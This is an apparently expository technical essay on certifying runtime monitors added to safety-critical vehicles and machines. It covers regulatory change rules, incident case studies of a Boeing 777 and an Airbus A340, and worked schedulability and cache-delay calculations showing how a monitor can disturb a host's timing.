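ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, has a chapter on change management. Its second edition dates from 2018. Under that chapter, engineers analyse the effect of each requested change before anyone decides whether to accept it. They then repeat the work that the change affects.

ISO 26262 also defines freedom from interference, a concept that fits monitors well. Two elements have it if a failure in one cannot spread to the other and violate a safety requirement. The standard grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest (the reverse of the aviation scale). If a monitor rated A shares a processor with steering software rated D, engineers must either show freedom from interference or develop the monitor to level D as well. The standard groups interference between software elements under timing and execution, memory, and the exchange of information.

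Freedom from interference concerns failures, so it does not require timing to stay the same. Even when a monitor works correctly and uses exactly its 2 milliseconds in every cycle, engineers need a scheduling analysis to check whether the steering still meets its deadline. To show freedom from interference, they must also show that a monitor stuck in an endless loop cannot delay the steering.

In December 2024, ISO published a further specification, ISO/PAS 8800, on the safety of AI in road vehicles, from development to monitoring in the field. Aviation authorities are working on their own rules for machine learning. Adding a conventional monitor does not change the evidence about a neural network's training data. If engineers use the monitor's recordings to retrain the network, however, they need new evidence about its behaviour.

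Following an ISO standard does not by itself give a manufacturer legal approval. Software updates come under UN Regulation 156, which entered into force on 22 January 2021 (UNECE, *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas*, 2021, in Spanish). In *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, the Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, names ISO 24089 as the closest standard for guidance on meeting the regulation.

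Regulation 156 covers the manufacturer's procedures as well as its vehicles. An authority assesses how the manufacturer prepares, checks and records updates, and issues a certificate that lasts at most three years, as slides by Intecs Solutions (2021) explain. The manufacturer then has to answer a set of questions about each update, which Driving Vision News' *Managing Software Updates for Smart Lights* (2026) lists:

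- What is the purpose of the update?
- Which systems or functions could it affect?
- Do any of them have type approval?
- Does the update affect whether those systems meet their requirements?
- Does it affect any of the parameters of a system's type approval?
- Did the manufacturer seek approval for the update?

For a monitor on a car's steering computer, the third answer is yes, because steering equipment has its own UN regulation, number 79. The fourth depends on the same timing analysis as in the aircraft example. The last question makes little sense unless some updates need no new approval. But as SecureWorld points out, an update that adds a function absent from the original approval needs validation and verification before release. A monitor is such a function, even if it never acts on the steering.

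When an update does affect an approval, the manufacturer applies for an extension or a new approval. In slides for the carmaker Stellantis, Zastrow (2021) listed several open points, including this route and the need for countries to harmonise their laws so that cars already on the road could receive such updates.

In April 2026, France proposed changes to a series of UN regulations, including those on steering and braking, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that indexes UN papers. The changes would let manufacturers apply for separate approvals of the software in new cars and in cars already registered, without repeating tests unnecessarily. Under Regulation 156, manufacturers define a software identification number for each relevant approval to keep track of versions. A working paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* would require this number for every approval that a manufacturer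 assesses when it updates registered cars, unless the manufacturer plans no software updates for the system concerned.

### Robots and other machines

In the European Union, industrial robots come under the Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023. It replaces a 2006 directive and, according to its corrected text, applies from 20 January 2027. It defines a "substantial modification" as a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan, made to a machine already on the market or in use. The change must also create a new hazard or increase an existing risk, and it must require either further guards or protective devices that involve changing the existing safety control system, or further measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

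Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for the modified machine or the affected part, including the duty to assess its conformity. They do not have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification does not affect.

This test is much narrower than the one for aircraft. A monitor that only records a factory robot arm's movements is unlikely to create a hazard, and if it creates none, adding it is not a substantial modification. A monitor that can stop the arm might cause it to drop a heavy part. If protecting workers from that requires a new device connected to the robot's safety controls, the factory may have made a substantial modification. Someone still has to assess the risk to determine whether it has. But a monitor that only changes the robot's timing, without creating a hazard or increasing a risk, falls outside the definition.

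### Does re-approval deter safety improvements?

The main objection to the regulators' approach is that it discourages people from making approved systems safer. US rules let a certificate holder submit a change because service experience indicates that it would improve safety, but the change still needs approval, which can be slow. An application to change a large airliner stays valid for five years, and most others for three. These are limits rather than typical durations, but they give an idea of how long approval can take.

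Manufacturers of replacement parts made a related complaint in 2009, when the FAA drafted new guidance on telling major changes from minor ones. The classification determines when and how closely the agency gets involved, as the draft in ASA (2009) explains. The Modification and Replacement Parts Association (MARPA) objected in *21.93 New Proposed Standards for Distinguishing Major/Minor Changes in Type Design* (2009) that the regulation did not oblige anyone to classify every change. It also worried that some clearly minor changes would need a supplemental type certificate, a fuller form of approval, according to AIN's *FAA Rewriting AC on Type Design Changes* (2010). MARPA is a trade group that was defending its members' interests, and its complaint was about parts in general. Still, resolving uncertainty about the classification costs money, and a company selling a cheap monitor may not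 want to spend it.

Even a small change to old software can be expensive. Under AC 20-115D, a company may modify approved software using the older standard it was written to, but only if the company has maintained its original plans, processes and development tools and can still use them. Otherwise, it has to update all its processes to DO-178C before making the change. For a 25-year-old controller whose compiler no longer runs on any available computer, that update could cost far more than the monitor. This is a good practical reason to leave the host's code unchanged, even if the company has to repeat the timing analysis.

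Regulators have some ways to reduce the burden. The FAA order allowed a shorter and less formal impact analysis for simple or less critical changes. A company could also get advance approval for its procedure for classifying changes and then make minor changes without further oversight, as long as the FAA agreed they were minor. EASA can reclassify a simple change as minor when it plans to make the change compulsory to correct an unsafe condition. For small aircraft, it publishes a set of standard changes that need no individual approval.

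The FAA's AC 00-69 recommends that developers of Level A and B software consider building in run-time protection mechanisms, because static analysis alone may not be adequate. Building them in from the start also avoids much of the later approval work, although this does not help owners of aircraft already in service. A manufacturer could reserve a slot in the schedule for a monitor, include the monitor in the original timing analysis, and verify its alarm threshold over a range of values. Under EASA's guidance, moving the threshold within that range later would not by itself make the change major.

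Delaying a monitor can lead to deaths. Suppose a monitor would prevent a dangerous failure that happens once in ten million flight hours, and the fleet flies two million hours a year. Each year of delay then carries about an 18 per cent chance of at least one such failure. But if the monitor also makes the steering miss a critical deadline once in a million hours, installing it without analysis would cause about two missed deadlines a year while preventing one failure every five years.

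Delay is a strong argument against full re-certification, which could hold up a useful monitor for years while engineers re-examine wings and engines that the monitor cannot affect. It is a much weaker argument against a new timing analysis of one computer, because engineers would need that analysis to discover the missed deadlines.

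## The view that evidence gathered in operation should count towards certification

Code reviews, tests and timing analyses are done before a changed system enters service, but a monitor produces evidence for as long as the system runs. In *Runtime Certification* (2008), the computer scientist John Rushby argued that some of this evidence should count towards approval, so that part of the certification work would take place during operation.

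Rushby wanted to keep the work done before deployment, which he thought had become so effective that accidents seldom happen in conditions the designers anticipated. He was more worried about unanticipated conditions, such as major structural damage to an aircraft. Software that tries to keep a damaged aircraft flying has to adapt in flight, and nobody can test it beforehand against every kind of damage. He also wanted monitors to catch failures in certified software, which was more controversial because certified software is not supposed to fail.

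### Standards and assurance cases

Any certification needs claims about what will not go wrong, evidence, and an argument that connects the two. Under a standard such as DO-178C, the applicant produces a prescribed set of evidence, but the claims and the argument stay mostly implicit. For example, the edition in force when Rushby wrote required tests of level A software to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Rushby pointed out that the purpose of these tests is unclear, since they might support a claim that the testing was thorough, that the requirements were good, or that the code does nothing unintended.

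In *Just-in-Time Certification*, Rushby (2007) reported that some certification experts saw better requirements as the real benefit of testing, because developers cannot pass the required tests with vague ones. He also cited a study that used static analysis, which examines code without running it, on level A and level B avionics software. The study found significant numbers of anomalies, at about the same rate in both levels, even though level A demands more testing.

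An assurance case sets out the claims and the argument in writing alongside the evidence, and the regulator or an independent assessor judges all three. The practice began in Britain after inquiries into several petrochemical disasters. Rushby accepted that standards work well in fields that change slowly, where long experience supports the prescribed methods. But a standard requires the kinds of evidence its writers expected, while an assurance case can use any evidence that supports a claim, including a monitor's records.

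### Checking the assumptions of a proof

Rushby wanted the argument in an assurance case to be a theorem where possible:

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

This means that the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ and the system design S together prove the requirement R. Some supporters of assurance cases preferred philosopher Stephen Toulmin's looser scheme, in which a claim may hold only "presumably". Rushby preferred to write down each doubt as another assumption. Software can then check the proof, and engineers can ask what supports each assumption and what would happen if it were false. A monitor can also check some of the assumptions while the system runs.

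In the steering example, R is that the steering task finishes within 15 milliseconds of its release. The proof might assume that the steering task needs at most 6 milliseconds of processor time, that the sensor task needs at most 3, and that nothing else delays them. A monitor could measure both tasks on every run. If the steering task once takes 7.6 milliseconds, the first assumption is false and the proof no longer applies, but the task still meets its deadline, finishing at 13.6 milliseconds. It would meet the deadline with any processor time up to 9 milliseconds, so a sharper proof could have assumed a limit of 9 milliseconds instead of 6. For this reason, Rushby suggested responses that range from logging a violated assumption to starting a recovery.

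This approach still faces the dispute about re-certification. The original proof was about S alone. With a monitor M attached, the system is S together with M, and R follows only if M does not disturb S. That is a new assumption, which needs its own evidence before the monitor's records can count towards certification.

### Anomalies and safety properties

Engineers do not write down every assumption, and a monitor cannot check all the ones they do. Rushby's second use for monitors was therefore to detect anomalies, meaning departures from the system's usual behaviour. The idea comes from computer security, where tools often work out a program's normal behaviour by analysing its code. This method does not help with design faults, because it treats faults already in the code as normal. Rushby proposed learning normal behaviour from test runs instead, since developers fix any fault that shows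 up in testing. An anomaly may then be a real error or a harmless situation that nobody tested. If harmless situations are more likely, he suggested only logging the anomalies. Testers could also use the log to find situations they had missed.

His third use was to monitor safety properties directly. He recommended taking these properties from the hazard analysis of the whole system, in which engineers study what could endanger the aircraft. He saw little to gain from monitoring the requirements of individual software units, because certified development is already good at making code match its requirements and the monitor would rarely find anything. In a serious failure, every unit may also be meeting its own requirements while the system as a whole goes wrong.

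### The Boeing 777

Rushby illustrated his proposal with two incidents from 2005. In one, a Malaysia Airlines 777 suffered an upset near Perth when a unit with six accelerometers sent false values to the autopilot and other systems. He wrote that the unit had restarted with two faulty accelerometers, although its restart algorithm assumed that at most one would be faulty. He did not think a monitor could have checked this assumption, because it is not always possible to tell which components are faulty.

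The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's official report, *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007), gives a different sequence. The fifth accelerometer failed in June 2001 but could still produce high false readings. The unit stopped using it and recorded the failure. But after the power was turned off and on again, the software did not check that record and treated the accelerometer as healthy. On 1 August 2005 the sixth accelerometer failed, and the unit went back to using the fifth. The upset began about a second later. The aircraft climbed from about 38,000 to 41,000 feet, and its indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots.

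An assumption monitor was probably feasible. At each start-up, it could have compared the recorded failures with the list of accelerometers that the software treated as healthy, and it would have had four years of start-ups to detect the mismatch. However, someone would have had to think of that check, and no certification test had covered this sequence of failures.

Pike and colleagues wrote that the software never reported the first failure. According to the ATSB, it did log a maintenance message, but Boeing did not require airlines to act on it, and they could decide on economic grounds when to replace the unit. An assurance case might have helped by linking that message to the safety claim that depended on it.

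An anomaly detector could have flagged accelerations unlike any seen in testing, but only once the unit was using the bad accelerometer again. One second might be long enough for software to switch to another data source, the response Rushby suggested, but not for a pilot to react. A monitor for unsafe airspeed would have reported the upset only once it was under way, and if it took its data from the same unit, it might have been wrong about whether the aircraft was flying too fast or too slowly. The cockpit display showed the aircraft close to both limits at the same time.

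In one runtime check, the flight computer compared the unit's acceleration values with those from an independent backup and limited the extreme ones. Boeing had kept this check even though analysis during development had indicated that such values could not occur. The ATSB concluded that it prevented a more severe upset. This is the best evidence from either incident for checking in operation what designers have concluded is always true.

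### The Airbus A340 and the missing deadline

In the other incident, on 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London ran short of fuel in the tanks that fed two of its engines, although it had plenty in other tanks. Two computers controlled the transfer of fuel between tanks, and the one with the higher self-assessed health rating was in charge. It stayed in charge even after it lost the ability to send commands.

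Rushby wrote that two engines flamed out, but the British investigator's report (Barnett 2007, *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007*) says that only one stopped. A second began to lose power but recovered when the captain opened the valves connecting the fuel supplies. The aircraft landed safely in Amsterdam on three engines. Fuel transfers had stopped almost eight hours before the first engine did.

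The failed requirement was that fuel should eventually reach the engines' tanks. This is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens, whereas a safety property requires that something bad never happens. A monitor can report a violation of a safety property when it occurs, and can sometimes prevent it by blocking the action that would complete it. It cannot do either for a liveness property because the good thing could still happen, as with the command that eventually gets a reply.

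A deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. Rushby's example was "the fuel pumps should activate at least once per hour". On this flight, a monitor with that rule would have raised the alarm about seven hours before the engine stopped. It could not have enforced the rule by blocking an action, because the rule is broken when an hour passes without the pumps activating. A deadline therefore has to leave enough time for a crew or a backup system to act.

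Choosing the deadline also takes knowledge of the system. According to Barnett, the computers normally keep between 17,200 and 18,200 kilograms of fuel in engine 1's tank while the centre tank has fuel. Once the centre tank is empty, the next transfer he describes starts when the engine's tank falls to 4,000 kilograms. On this flight, that tank took almost six hours to fall from 17,200 to 4,000 kilograms. Rushby's hourly rule might therefore raise false alarms late in a normal long flight. A better rule would raise an alarm if the engine's tank stayed below 17,200 kilograms for more than a few minutes while the centre tank had fuel.

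The A340 already had a rule much like this, and several others. These are the warnings that the crew should have received:

| Time (UTC) | Fuel in the tank for engine 1 | Warning due |
|---|---|---|
| 19:41 | Below 17,200 kg | Transfer from the centre tank has failed |
| 21:14 | Below 14,000 kg | The same warning again |
| 01:28 | Below 4,000 kg | Transfer from the trim tank (in the tail) has failed |
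| 02:28 | 2,000 kg | Transfer from the outer tanks has failed |
| 02:58 | 1,000 kg | Low fuel level |
| About 03:30 | Empty | The engine loses power |

The crew received none of the fuel warnings, because all of them had to come from the computer whose outputs had failed. A separate unit produced a backup low-fuel signal, but the warning system used it only if both fuel computers had failed, and one was still working. Barnett recommended a low-fuel warning that does not depend on the fuel control system. European rules already required one for small aeroplanes and for helicopters, but not for large airliners.

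Rushby blamed faulty requirements and concluded that monitoring the fuel computers' low-level requirements would not have caught the problem, but he was only partly right. Each computer contained a checking processor that should have shut down the computer in charge when that computer failed to send the low-fuel warning, and Barnett found that software errors prevented this. A monitor for that requirement might have worked, although it would have given only about half an hour's notice. The monitored properties on this aircraft were mostly good, but it lacked a warning that could reach the crew by another route.

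The crew looked at the fuel display six times after transfers stopped, never for more than about 12 seconds, and did not notice the problem. Their procedures did not require them to check how the fuel was distributed. Anyone who relied on the crew to catch a failed transfer was making an assumption about people, which is harder to monitor than a fuel level. In *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, Post, Woods and IJtsma (2025) argue that such assumptions often lead to breakdowns when they are mistaken, and that engineers should track them throughout a system's life.

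### Proofs, tests and monitors

Formal verification uses mathematical methods, such as model checking, to prove that a system meets its specification. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) contrasts model checking with testing, which covers only some of a system's possible behaviour. Monitoring covers even less of that behaviour, but it includes what the system is doing at the moment.

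| Method | What it examines | What a good result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | Every execution of a model | The requirement holds if the model and the assumptions are right | Whether the real system and its surroundings match the model |
| Testing | Some executions of the real system | Those executions were correct | All other executions |
| Monitoring | The present execution so far | The monitor has seen no violation yet | The rest of this execution, and all others |

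Rushby argued that methods used at runtime could even be more credible than the same methods used at design time. A designer has to anticipate every state the system might reach. Software that looks ahead during operation needs to consider only the states reachable from the current one, and perhaps only those in the near future. But looking ahead requires a model, so the result still depends on whether the model is right.

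A monitor can check an assumption that a proof leaves open if it can detect a violation while there is still time to respond. Rushby's example was the configuration data that sets each program's share of memory and time on a modern aircraft computer. This data can run to 50,000 lines, and there are too many possible configurations to test them all. A program could instead check only the configuration about to be installed, before the computer starts using it. If the check fails, the computer does not start, and the aircraft is still on the ground.

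Responding to a violated assumption is harder when the system is in motion. Abeywickrama and colleagues use the example of an inspection robot in a nuclear store, which slows down when radiation passes one threshold and stops to wait for retrieval when it passes a second. An airliner in flight cannot stop and wait. If a monitor times the steering task only when it finishes, and the task takes 10 milliseconds instead of 6, the monitor reports the violated assumption after the deadline has passed. That is too late to help that run, though the record is useful to investigators and for the next version of the assurance case.

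Acting on a violation can also make things worse. In May 1997, the display software on an American Airlines Airbus A300 registered a roll of more than 40 degrees per second, treated it as implausible and reset the displays. The roll was real, and the screens went blank while the pilots were trying to recover from a major upset. Rushby used this case to argue that the response to an alarm should take account of the safety of the whole aircraft.

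### Assurance cases that change in service

If a monitor's records are to count towards an approval, somebody has to decide how each record changes the case for approval. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose attaching monitors to individual claims. When a monitor detects a violated assumption, the software marks the claim as reopened. Engineers then sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and plan new evidence according to its cost and importance to safety. This would be a change impact analysis that starts from events in service as well as design changes.

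They also describe earlier work by Ferrando and colleagues that is very close to Rushby's proposal. Engineers using that approach write an assumption about the environment once, as a formal expression, and use it both in model checking and as a runtime monitor. Abeywickrama and colleagues have so far built only the design-time part of their own framework.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, put numbers on the claims. With r good observations and s bad ones, they calculate

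belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Their example is a neural network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before deployment it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. Adding one more miss to the count would lower belief by only 0.0004. They want a violation in service to have more effect than that, so their method immediately moves some of the belief to disbelief. Confidence then recovers gradually while the monitor finds no violations.

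The method was demonstrated only in a simulator, where the monitor has the position of every cone and can count the ones the network missed. On a real road, the monitor would have to get this information from another source, such as a second sensor, and its count would be only as accurate as that source.

Under the same counting rule, if each flight hour is one observation and nothing has gone wrong in n hours, the estimated chance of a failure in the next hour is 1/(n + 2). For a fleet that flies two million hours a year, this estimate would reach 10⁻⁵, the limit for a major failure, in about 18 days, 10⁻⁷ in five years, and 10⁻⁹, the limit for a catastrophic failure, in 500 years. These figures assume that the monitor detects every failure and that conditions stay the same. Evidence from operation could therefore add real support to claims about less severe failures, but nearly all the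 support for claims about catastrophic ones has to come from elsewhere.

Regulators act much faster on operational evidence against an approval than on evidence for one. Four weeks after the upset near Perth, the FAA ordered every operator of the 777 to return to an older version of the unit's software, in which other functions had happened to suppress the error.

The right response to ambiguous evidence is less clear. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a change in the data a system receives, which may leave the system safe but invalidate the measurements engineers used to set a monitor's alarm threshold. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), which concerns automated vehicles, takes the strict position that the safety argument must always be valid while a vehicle is in service, so engineers should update it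 before an unreasonable risk arises. For an airline, a reopened claim could mean anything from a note in a log to a grounded fleet, and the regulator would have to agree to the rules in advance.

*Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul et al., 2025), a study of robots that work alongside people, reports that practical applications of dynamic safety cases remain scarce. The FAA and EASA both expect aviation systems that use AI to be monitored in service, but *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) finds that practical guidance for this phase is still vague or leaves the process to developers and operators. An operator who adds a monitor today can show its records to the regulator, but would probably have to negotiate case by case how much approval work those records replace.

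## Whether timing can be analysed separately on one processor

Before a monitor goes into service, engineers must show that it doesn't disturb the host. They can often establish that it won't affect the host's results by showing that it writes nothing the host reads. That isn't enough to rule out an effect on the host's timing, because the two programs still take turns on one processor and share its cache.

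Baldovin (2014), in *Operating System Contribution to Composable Timing Behaviour in High-Integrity Real-Time Systems*, also contrasts a module's results with its timing. If engineers prove that a module computes the right results by itself, it still does so after they add other modules, but its execution time may change because the contents of the cache depend partly on which other modules ran recently.

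### The response-time equation

Engineers usually check deadlines on one processor by response-time analysis. The version here applies when each task has a fixed priority and the processor always runs the most urgent task that is ready. In its simplest form, a task's worst-case response time R is

R = C + Σ ⌈R / Tⱼ⌉ × Cⱼ

C is the task's own WCET. The sum covers every more urgent task j, with period Tⱼ and WCET Cⱼ. The brackets round up to a whole number, so ⌈R / Tⱼ⌉ is the number of times task j can become ready before the task under study finishes.

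R appears on both sides of the equation because the longer a task takes, the more often other tasks interrupt it. *Applying New Scheduling Theory to Static Priority Pre-emptive Scheduling* (Audsley, Burns and colleagues, 1993) solves the equation by repeated substitution. The method starts with a low guess, calculates a new value from it, and repeats until the value stops changing or passes the deadline. The calculation assumes the worst case, in which all the tasks become ready at the same moment.

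Suppose a flight computer runs these three tasks, listed from most to least urgent. Each task's deadline equals its period.

| Task | WCET (ms) | Period and deadline (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 3 | 10 |
| Navigation | 5 | 20 |
| Guidance | 10 | 40 |

For guidance, the first guess is its own 10 milliseconds:

- 10 + 1 × 3 + 1 × 5 = 18
- 10 + 2 × 3 + 1 × 5 = 21
- 10 + 3 × 3 + 2 × 5 = 29
- 10 + 3 × 3 + 2 × 5 = 29

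Guidance therefore responds within 29 milliseconds, 11 before its deadline.

### Adding a monitor

Now an operator adds a monitor that is more urgent than all three tasks and runs for 1 millisecond in every 10. It runs three times in the first 29 milliseconds, so one might expect guidance to finish at 32. But control and the monitor both become ready again at 30 and take another 4 milliseconds:

10 + 4 × 1 + 4 × 3 + 2 × 5 = 36

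A 1-millisecond monitor has delayed guidance by 7 milliseconds, although guidance still meets its deadline.

Such a delay can also change the host's results. If all the tasks start together and take their full time, guidance originally finishes at 29, and control can use the new guidance command in the run that starts at 30. With the monitor, control runs before guidance has finished and has to use the old command. A proof about guidance alone still holds after this change, but a proof about control and guidance together holds only if it allows for both orders.

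So far the example has ignored the cache. Suppose the monitor pushes some of control's data out of the cache, which adds 0.5 milliseconds to each control run. Guidance then finishes at 38 milliseconds. If it adds 1.1 milliseconds instead, the same sum gives 40.4, and guidance misses its deadline. Guidance actually finishes at 55.6, because another round of more urgent work starts at 40.

| Situation | Processor load | Guidance responds within |
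|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 80% | 29 ms |
| Monitor, no cache disturbance | 90% | 36 ms |
| Monitor adds 0.5 ms to each control run | 95% | 38 ms |
| Monitor adds 1.1 ms to each control run | 101% | Misses its 40 ms deadline |

In this example, guidance can meet its deadline right up to full load because the periods divide evenly into one another. The steering task in the earlier example missed its deadline at only 80 per cent load.

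### Less interference, slower detection

The operator could instead give the monitor the lowest priority and run it every 40 milliseconds. (With a period of 10 or 20, it could not be sure of finishing before its next run.) The other tasks no longer wait for it, and guidance goes back to 29 milliseconds. But now the monitor waits for everything else:

1 + 3 × 3 + 2 × 5 + 1 × 10 = 30

This matters because of detection latency, the longest time between a violation and the monitor's report of it. If each sample records the host's state when the monitor becomes ready, a violation that begins just after one sample is missed until the next, a full period later. The monitor then takes its response time to finish and report. Detection latency is therefore the period plus the response time, which is 10 + 1 = 11 milliseconds for the most urgent monitor and 40 + 30 = 70 milliseconds for the least urgent.

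There are also positions in between. The table gives response times and detection latency in milliseconds.

| Monitor's priority and period | Control | Navigation | Guidance | Detection latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 3 | 8 | 29 | None |
| Highest, every 10 ms | 4 | 9 | 36 | 11 |
| Just below control, every 10 ms | 3 | 9 | 36 | 14 |
| Highest, every 20 ms | 4 | 9 | 34 | 21 |
| Highest, every 40 ms | 4 | 9 | 30 | 41 |
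| Lowest, every 40 ms | 3 | 8 | 29 | 70 |

The lowest priority may be a poor choice for the monitor, even though it minimises delay to the other tasks. Moving the monitor to the highest priority, still at one run every 40 milliseconds, delays each of the other tasks by only 1 millisecond and cuts detection latency from 70 milliseconds to 41.

These figures assume that a more urgent task can interrupt a less urgent one at any instant, that switching between tasks takes no time, and that there are no other overheads, including cache effects. They also assume that the violation lasts until the next sample. A monitor that samples every 40 milliseconds could miss a fault that lasts less than that.

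Whether 70 milliseconds is too long depends on what the monitor is for. If it writes to a maintenance log, nobody will notice the delay. If it has to stop control from acting on bad data, control may already have used the data about seven times. In *A Compositional Monitoring Framework for Hard Real-Time Systems*, Pedro, Pereira and colleagues propose that engineers write the limit as a logical formula requiring the monitor to run within a stated time if a fault occurs. Engineers then check the monitor's maximum response time before the system goes into use. In the four-task example, a limit of 50 milliseconds on detection latency would rule out only the lowest-priority monitor.

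### Locks, late messages and measured times

Audsley and colleagues also give a fuller equation, with two additions that matter for monitors:

R = C + B + Σ ⌈(R + Jⱼ) / Tⱼ⌉ × Cⱼ

B is blocking, the time a task may wait for a less urgent task to release a lock. A monitor might lock several variables so that no other task changes them while it reads them. Even the lowest-priority monitor can delay the host this way. If it holds a lock on control's variables for 0.2 milliseconds, the worst-case response times of all three other tasks rise by 0.2 milliseconds under the locking rules that Audsley and colleagues assume.

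Jⱼ is the release jitter of task j, the longest delay between its nominal start time and when it becomes ready. Jitter affects monitors that run whenever a message arrives, because if one message is late and the next is on time, two runs fall close together. With a jitter of 5 milliseconds, the highest-priority monitor can run five times instead of four before guidance finishes, and guidance takes 37 milliseconds instead of 36.

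Baldovin reports an argument that, without special measures, engineers cannot analyse the timing of an operating system and its applications separately. He therefore built one operating-system kernel and redesigned another so that their own timing would vary less.

Engineers can add all these effects to the equation if they have sound bounds for them. Bounding the execution times themselves is often harder. On modern hardware, many engineers have only the longest time seen in tests, perhaps with a safety margin. Zini, Marković and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Butterflies*, show how a small error in such figures can have a large effect.

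The example has three tasks. The most urgent takes 12 milliseconds in every 50, and the next takes 30 in every 80. The third has three parts of 26, 25 and 10 milliseconds, and a deadline of 200 milliseconds. In this system, a more urgent task cannot interrupt a part that has started.

The third task normally finishes within 157 milliseconds. If the tasks together overrun by 2 milliseconds, it finishes at 159, but an overrun of 3 milliseconds raises its response time to 202, and it misses its deadline. The last part of the third task would have started at 147, and the 3-millisecond overrun delays it to 150, exactly when the most urgent task becomes ready again. That task runs until 162. By then the second task is also ready, and it runs until 192, so the last part of the third task finishes at 202.

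Most overruns in this example have only a proportionate effect, but the effect jumps sharply at total overruns of 3, 11 and 39 milliseconds. These jumps are not obvious from the normal schedule. This is a problem for the usual industrial remedy of leaving spare time in the schedule. Baldovin points out that engineers who do this know neither how much is enough nor how large their errors might be. An extra millisecond from a monitor could be harmless in every test and still bring the system close to one of these jumps.

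### Cache-related preemption delay

Interrupting a task to run a more urgent one is called preemption. When the interrupted task resumes, it may have to reload instructions or data that the other task pushed out of the cache. The extra time is called cache-related preemption delay. *Memory hierarchy in scheduling simulation* (Tran, Rubini and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding that this delay can reach 44 per cent of a task's worst-case execution time (WCET).

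A cache holds memory in blocks. To bound the delay, engineers work out which blocks the interrupted task would have used again and which cache locations the interrupting task uses. In the simplest kind of cache, where each piece of memory has only one possible location, the delay is at most the number of overlaps multiplied by the time it takes to reload a block. The equation then becomes

R = C + Σ ⌈R / Tⱼ⌉ × (Cⱼ + γⱼ)

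where γⱼ bounds the reloading that one run of task j can cause. Hahn (2014), in *Defining Compositionality in Execution Time Analysis*, describes an analysis of this form by Altmeyer and colleagues. In the four-task example, a γ of 0.5 milliseconds for the monitor gives guidance the same 38 milliseconds as before.

Tran and colleagues simulated a cache with 256 blocks, each of which took 8 microseconds to reload. A delay of 0.5 milliseconds corresponds to reloading about 63 blocks, a quarter of the total. A monitor that runs for 1 millisecond can load at most 125 blocks, so it can cause at most 1 millisecond of reloading. With that much delay, guidance would finish at exactly 40 milliseconds. The 1.1-millisecond delay that made guidance late would therefore require a more complicated cache, in which pushing out one block can cause several later misses. On such a cache, a monitor's own execution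 time doesn't limit the delay it can cause.

Engineers can analyse the host and the monitor separately to find the host's useful blocks and the blocks the monitor touches, then compare the two. But the original approval may not list the host's useful blocks, in which case engineers have to assume that every block the monitor touches was useful to the host.

A lowest-priority monitor never interrupts the host, so it causes no preemption delay, but it can still leave the cache in a worse state for the next control run. Hahn's definition of WCET covers this effect because it takes the longest time over all possible starting cache contents. An execution time measured over repeated runs of the same software may not include it, since the cache probably already held much of what the software needed.

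The delay estimate also affects how much software seems to fit on the processor. *Feasibility interval and sustainable scheduling simulation with CRPD on uniprocessor platform* presents a less pessimistic method than earlier ones. In simulations, it cut the calculated preemption delay by 30 to 50 per cent, and 5 to 12 per cent more task sets met their deadlines. Part of the delay attributed to a monitor may therefore come from the method of analysis.

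Preemption delay also changes which scheduling method is best. One alternative to fixed priorities is to run whichever ready task has the earliest deadline. On one processor, if preemption takes no time, this method meets every deadline whenever any method could. Phavorin, Richard and colleagues (2015) showed that this guarantee no longer holds when preemption takes time.

### When less work makes a task late

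It seems safe to assume that a schedule that meets its deadlines will go on meeting them if engineers make its tasks easier to schedule. The mathematician Ronald Graham showed that this can be wrong. In a review of the research, Djika, Plantec and colleagues, in *Can we design a model to identify scheduling anomalies?*, sort 29 examples of such anomalies into ten types and trace four of them to Graham:

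- shortening a task's execution time
- removing a rule that one task must wait for another
- raising a task's priority
- adding processors

The last type needs several processors, but some of the others occur on one. Djika and colleagues give an example with three tasks, here called X, Y and Z:

| Task | Priority | Execution time | Period | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Lowest | 1 | 6 | 4 |
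| Y | Middle | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Z | Highest | 1 | 6 | 4 |

At first, Z must wait until X has finished. Then engineers remove that rule:

| Time | Z waits for X | Z does not wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Y | Z |
| 1–2 | Y | Y |
| 2–3 | X | Y |
| 3–4 | Z | Y |
| 4–5 | Y | Y |
| 5–6 | Y | X |

If Z must wait for X, X finishes at 3 and Z at 4, and X, Y and Z all meet their deadlines. Without that rule, Z runs first, Y then runs twice in succession, and X finishes at 6, two units late. An operator could easily cause this by adding a monitor. If Z had to wait because X checked its input, and the monitor takes over that check, the wait seems unnecessary and the operator may remove the rule.

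The response-time equation reveals this problem. If all three tasks are independent, it gives X a response time of 1 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 6, which is past the deadline. The change would surprise only someone who relied on the old schedule or old tests and assumed that removing a restriction could not make timing worse.

In the basic equation, a shorter execution time can never increase a response time, because every term either falls or stays the same. This depends on the assumptions that tasks are independent and can preempt each other freely. If tasks cannot interrupt each other, for example, a task that finishes early may let a long task start just before an urgent one becomes ready. The urgent task must then wait for the long one to finish. Ridouard, Richard and Cottet (2004) found that shorter execution can also increase response times when tasks pause to wait for work on another processor.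 A monitor that waits for a reply from a separate device would be such a task.

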